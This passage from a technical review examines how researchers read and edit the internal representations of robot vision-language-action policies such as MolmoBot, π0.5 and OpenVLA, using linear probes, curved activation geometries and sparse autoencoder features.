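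A policy that receives only the current observation has a different problem, because it cannot tell how long a pause has lasted. *VREgo* (2026), which trains robots on demonstrations recorded with consumer VR headsets, reports a policy that often set an object down without releasing it. In the demonstrations, the hand stayed still for about a second between setting the object down and opening. When the gripper was closed, 144 of the policy's 155 predicted chunks contained a release, but always at step 48 of 50, and each new query postponed it again.

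The researchers changed one input at a time throughout an episode to find out which mattered. Flipping the recorded grasp state flipped the first predicted grasp command in 146 of 155 queries. Blanking the image, or redrawing the gripper in it, changed nothing. The policy used fixed noise, so random variation between queries can't explain the difference, but one episode is a small sample.

Self-driving researchers encountered a related problem earlier. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), low speed and no acceleration go together in recorded driving, so a car that learns from the recordings tends to stay stopped once it has stopped. When still, the car takes no action and MolmoBot issues a gripper command, each matching what usually accompanied stillness in its training data.

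### Progress under a changed instruction

The task-progress probe on π0.5 shows how much weak and strong decodability can differ. The layer-0 probe had an R² of 0.95, but its output barely changed when Bhardwaj and colleagues named a different object in the instruction and kept the recorded images and joint readings the same. This was true even late in the recording, when the robot had almost finished the original task and had not begun the new one.

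The choice of layer may explain this. In the paper's notation, layer 0 is the input to the first processing step, where image and text tokens have not yet exchanged information. If so, changing one word adds the same small vector to the averaged activation in every frame, regardless of the images, and a linear probe's output can shift only by a constant. The correct shift changes during the recording, because neither task has progressed at the start, and by the end one is complete and the other has not begun.

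Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore retrained the probe at layer 10 with examples of changed instructions, all carrying the substitute label τ = 1.0 (no progress). Adding the examples was not enough, because the probe could fit them by shifting its overall output level, and its outputs for the original and changed instructions barely separated. They added a penalty for each pair of activations from the same step:

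[m + φ(z) − φ(z′)]₊²

Here z comes from the original instruction and z′ from the changed one. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The margin m grows from 0.5 at the start of the episode to 2.5 at the end, so it is 1.5 halfway through. If the probe outputs 0.2 for z and 1.0 for z′ at that point, the penalty is (1.5 + 0.2 − 1.0)² = 0.49. The penalty is zero once the output for z′ exceeds the output for z by 1.5. Another term in the training objective ties the outputs to the progress labels.

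The retrained probe's output stayed near 1.0 under changed instructions and followed progress under the original ones, but its R² on ordinary episodes was only 0.33. The layer, the labels and the training objective all changed at once, so this drop can't be attributed to responding to language alone. Among probes trained the same way at other layers, those before layer 5 hardly responded to the instruction, and R² leveled off at 0.33 to 0.39 in the middle and later layers.

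Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but their definition requires a probe to follow a change without refitting, and they fitted this one to the same kind of change they tested. The probe may also have learned something simpler than progress. It would satisfy the penalty at every step if it detected any mismatch between the instruction and the recording and added a fixed 2.5 to its output. Tasks that begin the same way would be more informative. If the robot must open the same drawer to fetch either of two objects, opening it is real progress under both instructions, and a mismatch detector would give the wrong output.

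The first probe's failure to respond may have matched the policy's behavior. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran π0.5 with a different fruit named in the instruction, it still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. They also kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the target and another object, and the policy grasped the target in its new place in only 3 of 18 episodes. The policy seems to have learned where to reach in each scene, and changing the instruction did not affect its progress toward that place.

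In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the policy's response separately from the probe's. They kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible, reachable object. In one LIBERO suite, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Linear probes nevertheless recovered the newly named object accurately. The ten scenes each had six possible targets, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the scene. But the target's name is in the prompt, so the probes may only have recovered it from there.

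These policies do respond to language in some settings. On a LIBERO suite where several tasks share a scene, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. On the suite used for the target changes, the same replacement cut it only from 98.2% to 64.9%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports average success on LIBERO of 51.7% for π0.5 and 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT with no instruction. Where the scene reveals the task, ordinary episodes can't show whether a policy, or a probe fitted to its activations, depends on the instruction.

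### When the altered scene is unfamiliar

Changing one physical quantity without changing others that normally vary with it can produce situations absent from the policy's training data. Statisticians have the same problem with permutation importance, a method that shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much a model's predictions worsen. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that the shuffled records may describe retired children, or people who graduated from high school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) considers two correlated inputs, only one of which affects the outcome. Shuffling creates combinations missing from the training data, so random forests and neural networks have to extrapolate, and the method then exaggerates the importance of correlated inputs.

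*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes its contact interventions as out of distribution for MolmoBot. This matters more when a probe fails to track contact than when it succeeds, because the unfamiliar scenes are unlikely to explain a success. A probe may fail because the policy computes contact only for familiar images, or because the policy's activations have moved outside the range in which the probe's weights are accurate.

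The frozen view has a milder version of this problem. Two identical frames are probably common in training while the fingers close, but probably rare halfway to an object, where a scripted planner would seldom stop. The pause may therefore show more about how the policy extrapolates than about how it tracks phase during an uninterrupted reach. The test is still relevant because a real robot may well stop for reasons that never arose in training. Changed instructions can also combine familiar words and objects in ways that were absent from training.

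Researchers can limit the problem by choosing which changes to make. The MolmoBot teleports kept objects on their supporting surfaces and within the benchmark's usual range of placements. The researchers also recorded the crossed data again after the robot had executed one chunk, when the policy once more had its usual earlier frames. Similar scores on both recordings would suggest that the missing frames made little difference. Researchers can also measure how far the altered activations lie from ordinary ones, and treat a failure as inconclusive if its activations fall far outside the ordinary range.

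*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes replacement values that respect the correlations between inputs, which avoids impossible records. But a robot experiment that did the same would move the object into the gripper only when the fingers were about to close, so it could not separate contact from closure. Moving the object in small steps is a compromise, because it shows how far the scene can depart from ordinary data before the probe's output stops following the true value.

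## Quantities that occupy several directions or a curve

An accurate linear probe finds a direction in activation space that researchers can use to read a physical quantity, such as distance or wrist angle. The activation may also move in other directions as the quantity changes, and the probe's score does not depend on that movement. Naming the direction after the quantity may therefore leave out part of how the policy represents that quantity.

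### Reading a value and following it

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* illustrates the problem with three activation numbers that depend on a quantity t:

φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t)

As t grows, the activation moves along a helix. A probe that reads only the first number recovers t with an R² of 1. Suppose a researcher tries to change t from 0 to π by adding π to that number. The activation moves from (0, 1, 0) to (π, 1, 0), but the correct activation for t = π is (π, −1, 0). The probe outputs π, but any later layer that uses the second number still receives its value for t = 0.

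To stay on the helix, the researcher would have to move in the direction (1, −sin t, cos t). This is (1, 0, 1) at t = 0 and (1, 0, −1) at t = π. A fixed direction v can follow a quantity only if

φ(t + δ) − φ(t) ≈ vδ

for every t and δ in the relevant range. A straight line meets this condition. On the helix, the probe's direction (1, 0, 0) meets it only for whole turns, when the cosine and sine return to their old values.

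The paper uses the term "realized geometry" for the path that activations trace when one quantity changes and everything else stays fixed. In MolmoBot's three-dimensional position codes, straight paths through the room stay nearly straight in activation space. Its codes for distance and wrist angle are more complicated.

### Two codes for distance

An error of a few centimeters in a robot's estimate of the distance to its target hardly matters from halfway across a table, but up close it can make the fingers miss. The researchers suspected that a single direction would not be precise enough for both ranges, so they split their MolmoBot data into near states (below 15 cm) and far states (15 to 70 cm).

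They then tested whether the two ranges shared directions in the backbone. They fitted a distance probe to the far states, removed its direction from all activations, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this up to 32 times. After each removal they fitted fresh probes to measure how much distance information was left. Removing 32 far directions cut the far R² from 0.84 to nearly zero, but the near R² was still 0.71. Removing near directions instead reduced the near R² much more than the far R². The main results were the same in the last layer of the action expert.

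To get one direction for each range, the researchers fitted two probes to all the states but clipped the labels at 15 cm:

| True distance | Label for the "meter" probe | Label for the "centimeter" probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 15 cm | 5 cm |
| 12 cm | 15 cm | 12 cm |
| 40 cm | 40 cm | 15 cm |

The meter probe reached an R² of 0.81 within its range, and the centimeter probe reached 0.70 within its own. Each probe's output leveled off outside its range. When the researchers plotted one output against the other, the states formed an L.

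The cosine between the two probes' weights was 0.04, so they were nearly perpendicular. But activations contain so many numbers that quite different weights can predict a label about equally well. Even two copies of the same probe, fitted to different halves of the houses, had a cosine of only about 0.23. Dividing 0.04 by 0.23 roughly corrects for this noise and gives 0.17, which corresponds to an angle of about 80°.

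The two probes had different labels, so the clipping itself might have made their directions differ. The researchers checked this with synthetic activations that encoded distance along a single random direction, with added noise and an offset for each scene. The same procedure gave nearly parallel probes, with a cosine of 0.95. Probes fitted separately to near and far states, without clipping, had a cosine of 0.92 on the synthetic data and 0.04 on MolmoBot. The procedure therefore does not produce perpendicular probes when distance is encoded along a single direction.

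The synthetic data were probably much cleaner than the real activations, though, since two different probes agreed better on them than two copies of one probe did on MolmoBot. Synthetic data with enough noise to lower the ceiling to 0.23 would have been a stricter control.

A low cosine between near and far probes is also weak evidence for two codes on its own. For the direction from the gripper to the target, the cosine was 0.08, against a ceiling of 0.13, yet a single probe worked at all ranges. Using separate probes reduced the far error by at most 1.1° and increased the near error by up to 3°. But for distance, separate probes beat a single full-range probe, even after the researchers rescaled and shifted the full-range probe's output on each side of the cutoff. That comparison and the erasure test are better evidence for two codes than the cosine.

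The codes may not be separate in any deeper sense, because a single curve that runs one way at short distances and then bends would also produce an L. The researchers chose the 15 cm cutoff as a compromise between the two ranges, and the cosines stayed below their ceilings for cutoffs up to about 30 cm, so the network does not necessarily switch codes at a particular distance. The erasure test also does not show that each code has 32 dimensions, because removing an imprecisely estimated direction leaves behind part of the signal, which the next probe can pick up.

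Whatever the exact shape, labeling the meter probe's direction "distance" would be misleading. A safety monitor that used the probe to slow the arm within 5 cm of an object would get almost the same reading at 5 cm as at 12 cm. An ordinary full-range probe has the same problem, because far states dominate its fit. Reporting R² separately for each range would reveal this.

The limited-precision explanation is plausible, because the far probe's typical error of about 3.6 cm would be too large for grasping, but it is untested. The backbone may instead use different visual cues at close range, where the object fills much of the wrist camera's view.

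### The wrist angle as an open arc

A hand that makes a full turn returns to its original orientation, so a circle would be the natural shape for representing the wrist angle. To test whether MolmoBot represents it this way, the researchers set the wrist joint to 38 evenly spaced angles from −172.8° to 172.8°, kept the other joints fixed and rendered camera images at each angle. They recorded the action expert's activations at layer 9 and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most.

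The activations traced an open arc whose ends were far apart, although the hand's orientations at the two ends differed by only about 14°. On an evenly spaced circle, the two ends would be about an eighth of the diameter apart.

This is probably because the action expert receives the raw joint reading, which does not wrap around. The full-turn experiment in the first section supports this, since the backbone's activation returned to its start but the action expert's did not, even after several turns. The helix may reflect how the action expert's inputs combine, with the joint reading as the coordinate that keeps growing and the images as the part that repeats.

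In another sweep, the researchers tilted the gripper by 30° and rotated the direction of the tilt around the vertical axis. The activations again formed an open arc, but the arm could cover only 228° of the full turn. Part of a circle would also look like an open arc, so this result does not distinguish an open curve from a circle.

An open arc preserves useful information about a joint with limits. To go from 170° to −170°, MolmoBot's wrist can't turn 20° forward and must turn 340° back. "Wrist joint angle" is therefore a better label for this code than "hand orientation". The distinction also matters when researchers edit the code, and a later section describes how the arm responds.

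### How input format shapes the code

Whether a code can close into a loop depends on what the network receives:

| Input | After a full turn | 179° compared with −179° |
|---|---|---|
| Raw joint reading | 360° higher | 358° apart |
| Angle wrapped to ±180° | Identical | 358° apart |
| Sine and cosine of the angle | Identical | Nearly identical |
| Camera image | Identical | Nearly identical |

If all of a network's inputs repeat after a full turn, its activations must repeat as well. Designers can therefore decide in advance whether the network can count turns. The walking policy in *Around the World* (2026) controls a 270-gram robot whose leg joints rotate continuously, and it receives sines and cosines so that identical poses produce identical inputs. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) addresses the same issue in a VLA's outputs by wrapping joint angles into the range from −180° to 180° before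 training and adding a loss term that accounts for the remaining jump between those two values.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, found the closed shape that MolmoBot's action expert lacks. They trained small networks to predict how an encoded camera image changes after an action. One environment was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints whose angles are periodic. Its encodings varied mainly along four directions, as expected from

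(cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the joint angles. In other environments, the position of the gripper or another moving agent followed roughly straight directions. The training objective did not prescribe either shape.

Activations can form a loop when the inputs repeat, but the loop may be irregular. In a 332° sweep, the activations of MolmoBot's backbone ended near where they began but did not form a clean circle.

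A circular quantity can also occupy far more than the two directions a circle needs. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied large video encoders with clips of a rolling ball. Units that respond to different directions of motion together formed a ring. But when the researchers repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction, it took about 40 to 50 rounds before they could no longer decode the ball's direction of motion. They also tried to set the decoded motion to a chosen angle. Changing one probe direction left an average error above 80°, barely better than the 90° expected from random angles, while changing all of them reduced the error to under 0.5°. They measured these errors by decoding the edited activations, so the results don't show that any later computation depends on the probe directions.

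### Quantities that lie in the future

A probe for the present can use the same direction for every candidate action, but Jeong and colleagues argue that a probe for the future generally can't, because the outcome depends on what the robot does next.

Suppose that a mug is at height h, that g is 1 if the gripper holds it and 0 if not, and that a candidate action chunk raises the gripper by s. The mug's height after the chunk is

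h + gs = (h, g) · (1, s).

The activation only needs to contain the mug's height h and a value g that is 1 if the gripper holds the mug and 0 otherwise. If the action raises the gripper by s, the mug's future height is h + sg. The direction for predicting it from (h, g) is therefore (1, s), which changes with the action. Adding a fixed multiple of s to the prediction would not be enough, because raising the gripper moves the mug only if the gripper holds it.

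Jeong and colleagues generalize this idea with the signature of an action chunk, a list of integrals over the commands. The simplest entries are each command's total over the chunk. Higher-order entries also depend on the order in which commands occur. In their definition, a quantity ψ has a linear probe if

ψ(state after action u) = λ(x) · γ(u),

where λ(x) is the representation of the current state x and γ(u) is the reading direction for action u.

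Their theorem states that for any finite set of quantities and any error tolerance, some finite representation λ allows all of them to be predicted this way, with each γ computed linearly from the action's signature. It holds under several conditions:

- The commands enter the equations of motion linearly and have bounded size.
- The equations and the quantities are analytic, meaning that power series describe them locally.
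- All motions that start in the chosen region of states stay within a bounded region.
- The derivatives do not grow too fast, and the time horizon is short enough for the series to converge.

The second condition is hard to meet in manipulation because forces can jump when a finger touches an object, and standard models of rigid contact and friction are not analytic at such moments.

The theorem proves that a suitable representation exists, but not that training produces one. The proof constructs the representation by hand from derivatives of the equations of motion, and Jeong and colleagues state that they don't assume a trained VLA's representation matches it. The construction also uses the true physical state, which a robot's cameras may not fully reveal, and it can be very large. With seven commands, it needs 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 numbers per quantity for terms up to second order, and 4,681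 for terms up to fourth order.

### Testing action-dependent probes

Jeong and colleagues first tested a simple simulated vehicle for which the series ends after three terms. If p is its sideways position and θ its heading, the future sideways position is

p + θS₁ + S₂₁,

where S₁ is the distance driven and S₂₁ measures turning that happens before driving. Suppose the vehicle starts straight ahead, drives at a speed of 1.25 for one second, and turns at a rate of 2.2 for the first half and −2.2 for the second. Its heading averages 0.55, so S₂₁ = 1.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.69. Turning in the opposite order gives −0.69, although the distance driven and the net turning are the same.

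The probe predicted all 671 candidate actions to within rounding error (3 × 10⁻¹⁶). This confirms the algebra, but it was guaranteed because the representation came from the same formula. In an artificial policy built on this representation, moving along the corresponding direction raised the expected sideways position from 0 to 0.134 and then to 0.255.

The researchers ran a test with OpenVLA-OFT on a LIBERO task in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they ran 32 eight-step action chunks, restoring the simulator to the same state before each one. These were the policy's own chunk and 31 smooth variations of it. They then predicted the mugs' positions after each chunk in held-out episodes.

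| R² for the position after the chunk | Probe for the current position | Fixed direction fitted to the future | Fixed direction plus action | Action-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, height | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| White mug, x | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| White mug, y | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, x | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
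| Yellow-and-white mug, y | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The probe for the current position is a weak baseline because using it amounts to assuming that the chunk moves nothing. Jeong and colleagues emphasize the large gain over this baseline, but most of it comes from refitting a fixed direction to the future position, without any information about which chunk the robot executed. Refitting works without that information because the policy computes its own chunk from the same activations, and the other candidates were variations on that chunk.

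The advantage of an action-dependent direction is clearer when the probe predicts only the change in position. For the yellow-and-white mug's x coordinate, R² rose from 0.66 with a fixed direction to 0.80 with the action added and 0.90 with an action-dependent direction. For the end effector, adding the action was enough, as expected, because the commands directly specify its movement. Flexible neural networks improved on the action-dependent probe by at most about 0.03. The evidence supports a linear, action-dependent code, but only for one policy on one task.

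The same experiment showed that a direction used to read a quantity can fail to control it as intended. The researchers tried to bring the white mug closer to its plate by moving the activation along the direction that reads the current distance between them, but the mug ended up farther away in all 20 test states, by a median of 11.3 mm. Moving the activation along a direction computed from the action-dependent probe and the derivatives of the network's action head brought the mug 11.9 mm closer.

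### Features with more than one dimension

All these probes start from a quantity that a researcher chose. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the subject of the next section, instead learn a large dictionary of features without labels, and each feature is a single direction. An SAE tends to cover a curve with many features, each active on a short stretch of it.

Labeling by regression is harder when several features represent one quantity. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly over its range and four on/off features each cover a quarter of it. A probe that uses all four reaches an R² of 0.94. Alone, the feature for the last quarter reaches 0.56 and the one for the second quarter only 0.06. A researcher who tested the features one at a time could easily miss that they belong together.

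Block-sparse featurizers replace each direction with a small subspace. They approximate an activation x as

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g,

where the rows of D_g span the subspace for feature g, z_g is a short list of coordinates, and only a few features are active at once. The length of z_g indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block can indicate a value. With one coordinate per block, the method reduces to an SAE. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows that one three-coordinate block can reconstruct the helix that an SAE splits into many features.

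The paper trained both kinds of featurizer on about 52 million token activations from 45,344 robot episodes. In MolmoAct2, the best single block predicted robot state and task progress better than the best single SAE feature, especially in the middle and later layers. This comparison favors blocks, since each gives the probe three numbers instead of one. A fairer test of the grouping would compare a block with the best three SAE features.

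Larger blocks did not use all their dimensions. Blocks with 16 coordinates had an average stable rank of about 5.3. Stable rank estimates how many directions matter by dividing the total variance by the variance along the strongest direction. The chosen block size is therefore only an upper limit on a feature's dimension.

Some individual blocks combined information that separate labels would have split:

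- A gripper block in MolmoAct2 formed an X-shaped cloud that reflected both how far the gripper was open and which side of it an image patch showed. Two SAE features covered one side each.
- A block for robot state in the same model formed three looping branches. Position along a branch followed the numerical value of a state reading, and the block also reflected which reading it was.
- A block in π0.5 varied with the end effector's x, y and z position, although the model receives joint angles. The plotted points came from a single episode, so elapsed time or another quantity that changed during the movement could explain part of the pattern.

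Some quantities don't need several dimensions. In MolmoAct2's late-layer representation of where to reach, editing a single SAE feature redirected the arm about as well as editing a single block. The feature edit reproduced 98.2% of the effect of swapping in the whole activation, and the block edit reproduced 99.7%.

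## Naming features found by a sparse autoencoder

A probe starts from a logged quantity and finds a direction in activation space that predicts it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces thousands of unlabeled directions, and researchers then have to work out which of them match logged quantities.

### How an SAE splits an activation

Networks seem to represent more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several quantities. This is called superposition. An SAE tries to undo the mixing by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues use, an encoder turns the activation x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero:

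f(x) = max(0, Wx + b)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ, with αᵢ = γᵢfᵢ(x)

Each uᵢ is a direction of length 1, γᵢ is a learned scale, and αᵢ is the feature's strength. W, b, c, γ and u are all fitted together to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes total feature strength. For example, suppose x = (3, 4), c = 0, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild x with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild x alone with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. The loss therefore favors giving a frequent combination its own direction.

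Nothing in the loss refers to the robot, so a feature may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. Many features also never fire. Jin and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on OpenVLA's last layer, and only 8% (about 2,600) were ever active.

An SAE can reconstruct a policy's activations well and still miss something the policy depends on. One SAE accounted for 99.5% of the variance in OpenVLA's activations, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the activations with its reconstructions, the policy's success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. On π0.5, the same replacement left success above 95% at every layer they tried. Even if every feature in the OpenVLA dictionary were named, the names would leave out something important to the policy.

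### Matching features to the log

The simplest method is to correlate every feature with every logged quantity and keep the strongest match. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* uses a variant for yes-or-no concepts. Its score is the difference between a feature's average activation in tasks that involve the concept and its average in tasks that don't, divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by the share of samples in which the feature is active. The paper applied this score to more than 520 SAEs and lists 79 concepts.

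Multiplying the difference by how often a feature is active favors common features over specific ones. A feature with a difference of 2 standard deviations that is active 5% of the time scores 0.10, while one with a difference of 0.3 that is active half the time scores 0.15. Comparing whole tasks also makes it hard to separate a concept from the scenes where its tasks take place.

Another option is to regress each feature on all the logged quantities at once and split the explained variance among them. Suppose gripper closure alone explains 64% of a feature's variance, height alone explains 49%, and both together explain 65%.

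- Closure adds 65 − 49 = 16 points that height can't explain.
- Height adds 65 − 64 = 1 point that closure can't explain.
- The other 48 points could belong to either.

"Closure" is the better name, but most of the explained variance is shared between closure and height, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Splitting the shared variance equally would credit height with 25 points, making a feature that may have nothing to do with height look partly like a height feature.

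Regression can also go in the other direction, predicting a quantity from one feature. For each of ten robot-state and progress variables, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports the best R² that any single feature achieves on held-out episodes. This is useful for comparing dictionaries, but it can be used to name at most one feature per variable. Taking the best of thousands of held-out scores also inflates the result.

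Correlation and R² have a further weakness when features are sparse. Suppose a log has 2,000 frames, with the gripper closed in 1,000 of them. A feature fires on 200 frames, and the gripper is closed in 190 of these. The feature almost never fires at the wrong time, but its correlation with closure is only 0.3, which gives an R² of 0.09, because it is silent in most of the closed frames. Precision and recall describe this case better:

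- precision = 190 / 200 = 0.95, the share of the feature's firings in which the gripper is closed
- recall = 190 / 1,000 = 0.19, the share of closed frames in which the feature fires

Precision has to be compared with the base rate. Here the gripper is closed in half of all frames, so a feature that fired at random would have a precision of about 0.5. If the gripper were closed in 95% of frames, a precision of 0.95 would be no better than chance.

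### MIND's naming rule

Ahmed and colleagues built a naming rule on precision and recall as part of MIND, a method for detecting and explaining robot failures. They set all its thresholds before examining any feature. It works as follows:

1. Fix a list of state and decision concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closes next", before looking at the activations.
2. Fit the SAE on some frames and set others aside for naming. For OpenVLA, even-numbered frames went to the SAE and odd-numbered ones to naming.
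3. Choose a firing level. A feature counts as firing when its strength exceeds 0, 10%, 20% or 30% of the highest value it reached during fitting.
4. Compute precision and recall for every combination of concept and level.
5. Discard combinations with a precision below 0.9, a recall below 0.05 or fewer than 50 firings.
6. Of the remaining combinations, give the feature the concept with the highest recall.
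7. Repeat the test on held-out episodes with the same concept and level. The same floors apply, and the firings must also come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one of them.

For decision concepts, the researchers also fix the feature at a high value while the robot runs, a test that the next section covers.

The example feature might behave like this at the four levels:

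| Firing level | Frames fired | Gripper closed | Precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 255 | 0.85 | 0.26 | Precision too low |
| 10% | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.19 | Allowed, highest recall |
| 20% | 120 | 117 | 0.98 | 0.12 | Allowed |
| 30% | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.04 | Too few firings, recall too low |

The feature gets the name "gripper closed" at the 10% level. The gripper is very probably closed when the feature fires, but it may well be closed when the feature doesn't fire too. With a recall floor of 0.05, a feature can keep a name while missing 19 out of 20 frames where the name applies.

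### How many names held

On OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues tested the names on initial states not used for fitting or naming. Depending on the LIBERO suite, 15 to 31 features kept names for decisions and 13 to 28 kept names for states. They applied the same rule to five controls: raw coordinates of the activation, random directions, neurons, shuffled labels, and a dictionary fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA. None of the controls produced a name that passed the test.

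The contrast was smaller on LingBot-VLA, which has a separate action expert, and on π0.5. The table counts the concepts for which at least one feature's name held.

| Policy and task | SAE features | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot (74 concepts) | 37 to 39 | 29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell (74 concepts) | 16 to 23 | 14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 42 to 53 | 13 to 16 | 8 to 11 |
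| π0.5 backbone, real robot, pot and lid | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 backbone, real robot, stacking cups | 6 | 0 | 0 |

For LingBot-VLA, the table gives the range over two SAEs trained from different random starts and, for coordinates, the better result from counting either high or low values as firing. On the bell task, the weaker SAE yielded only two more named concepts than the coordinates did. Ahmed and colleagues explain that many directions in an action expert already track the action it is producing, so an SAE is not needed to find one. The SAE's advantage over the coordinates was largest for state concepts.

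The comparison favors the SAE in two ways. Its dictionary has four times as many entries as the layer has coordinates, so it has more chances to find a match. The firing levels also stop at 30% of the maximum, which suits features that are usually zero. A raw coordinate is almost never zero and might need a much higher threshold to become selective. These advantages could account for part of the lead on LingBot-VLA, but they less easily explain why every control failed completely on OpenVLA.

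A large number of named features is impressive only if a control fails to match it. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues separately counted concepts that are true at every action token at once, such as an open hand. In the pot-and-lid task, 3,231 random directions in the action expert passed the test for such concepts, compared with 61 SAE features. One direction there accounts for 34% of the variance and predicts the hand command perfectly, so a random direction that overlaps it even slightly can pass.

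Another problem is that a "decision" feature in the action expert may partly reflect the network's input. At the last refinement step, 57% to 59% of the variance on the real robot was a copy of the action being written, which is part of that input. At the first step, where the input is pure noise, the SAE yielded no named concepts and raw coordinates yielded four per task.

### General and episode-specific features

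A feature can have a clear meaning and still be of little use if it fires only in one kitchen or on one demonstration. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) call such features "memorized" and conclude that most features of robot policies are of this kind.

They averaged each frame's tokens into a single vector and trained SAEs on these averages. To sort the features, they labeled 30 by hand, 15 general and 15 memorized, and fitted a logistic classifier to four statistics:

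- how many times the feature switches on per episode,
- the share of episodes in which it fires,
- its average strength, and
- how long it stays on, relative to the length of the episode.

They fitted one classifier for LIBERO and another for DROID, then applied them to every layer.

| Policy and data | Features classified | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on LIBERO, four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
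| π0.5 on DROID, four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues put more weight on the trend than on the percentages: larger and more varied training data went with a larger share of general features. They also state that the classifier probably underestimates generality, and its coefficients show how. For LIBERO, the probability that a feature is general is 1 / (1 + e^−s), with

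s = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × strength − 0.36 × run length.

One feature fires when the robot is in its starting pose, which happens once per episode. It appears in 73% of episodes, regardless of scene or task, with a strength of 0.037 and a run length of 0.127. These values give s = −1.02 and a probability of 0.27, so the classifier labels it memorized.

Even a feature that fired once in every episode would only reach about −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51, or a probability of 0.38, unless it were far stronger than this one. Many LIBERO tasks involve one grasp, one lift and one release, so the classifier would label a feature that marks just one of these events as memorized, however general it is. On DROID, the classifier rejected a feature for grasping lids because episodes with lids are too rare in the dataset, even though the feature fired for metal, glass, paper and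 plastic lids.

Ahmed and colleagues dispute the conclusion on different grounds, arguing that it results from averaging over tokens and from names that nobody tested on new episodes. The first point is plausible because each frame of π0.5 has 768 image tokens and far fewer text tokens. The average therefore mostly describes the scene's appearance, which is what differs between episodes.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* shows that averaging can discard information the policy needs. Replacing π0.5's action-token activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on averages reduced success to 3%, compared with 81% for an SAE trained on separate tokens. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT were 7% and 80%. But averaging made almost no difference on SmolVLA, and the averaged version did better on two other policies. The collapse on OpenVLA-OFT also disappeared when the researchers changed how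 they wrote the reconstruction back into the network. The experiment measures lost information and doesn't test whether features are general.

Other evidence counts against the explanation. Swann and colleagues also trained SAEs on individual text tokens, while still averaging the image tokens for each camera. These SAEs were harder to interpret than SAEs trained on averaged tokens, and fewer than ten features per layer showed signs of generality. The researchers suggest that such SAEs need more training data. The experiment only partly tested MIND's claim because the image tokens were averaged.

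MIND's numbers also don't show that most features are general. At most 59 of the 16,384 features (under 0.4%) in an OpenVLA dictionary kept their names. Swann and colleagues classified 0.45% of OpenVLA's features as general, but they used a different test. MIND's figure is a minimum, because a general feature fails its test if the feature's meaning is not on the concept list. The result shows that dozens of features keep their meaning in new episodes, but not what the other 99.6% do. To settle the question, researchers would need to train averaged and token-by-token SAEs on the same episodes and apply the same test of generality to both.

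In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) further divide general features into "reactive" ones, which describe the present, and "predictive" ones, which contain information about the future. They add three statistics to the four that Swann and colleagues use. Two of the new ones are the R² with which a feature's current strength explains the next stretch of actions, and how often a feature that is on now is still on several steps later. Persistence alone is poor evidence of prediction, because a feature tied to one scene stays on throughout an episode and would score very high on the second measure. Mai, Zhu and Do find the clearest predictive structure in policies that first generate a future image or representation and then choose an action.

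### Ranking features by key moments

Jin and colleagues start from events instead of a concept list. They find key moments from the path of the end effector and group similar moments within each task. They then score every feature by comparing its activation within five steps of a key moment with three templates: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. They subtract the average activation first, so a constant activation scores zero.

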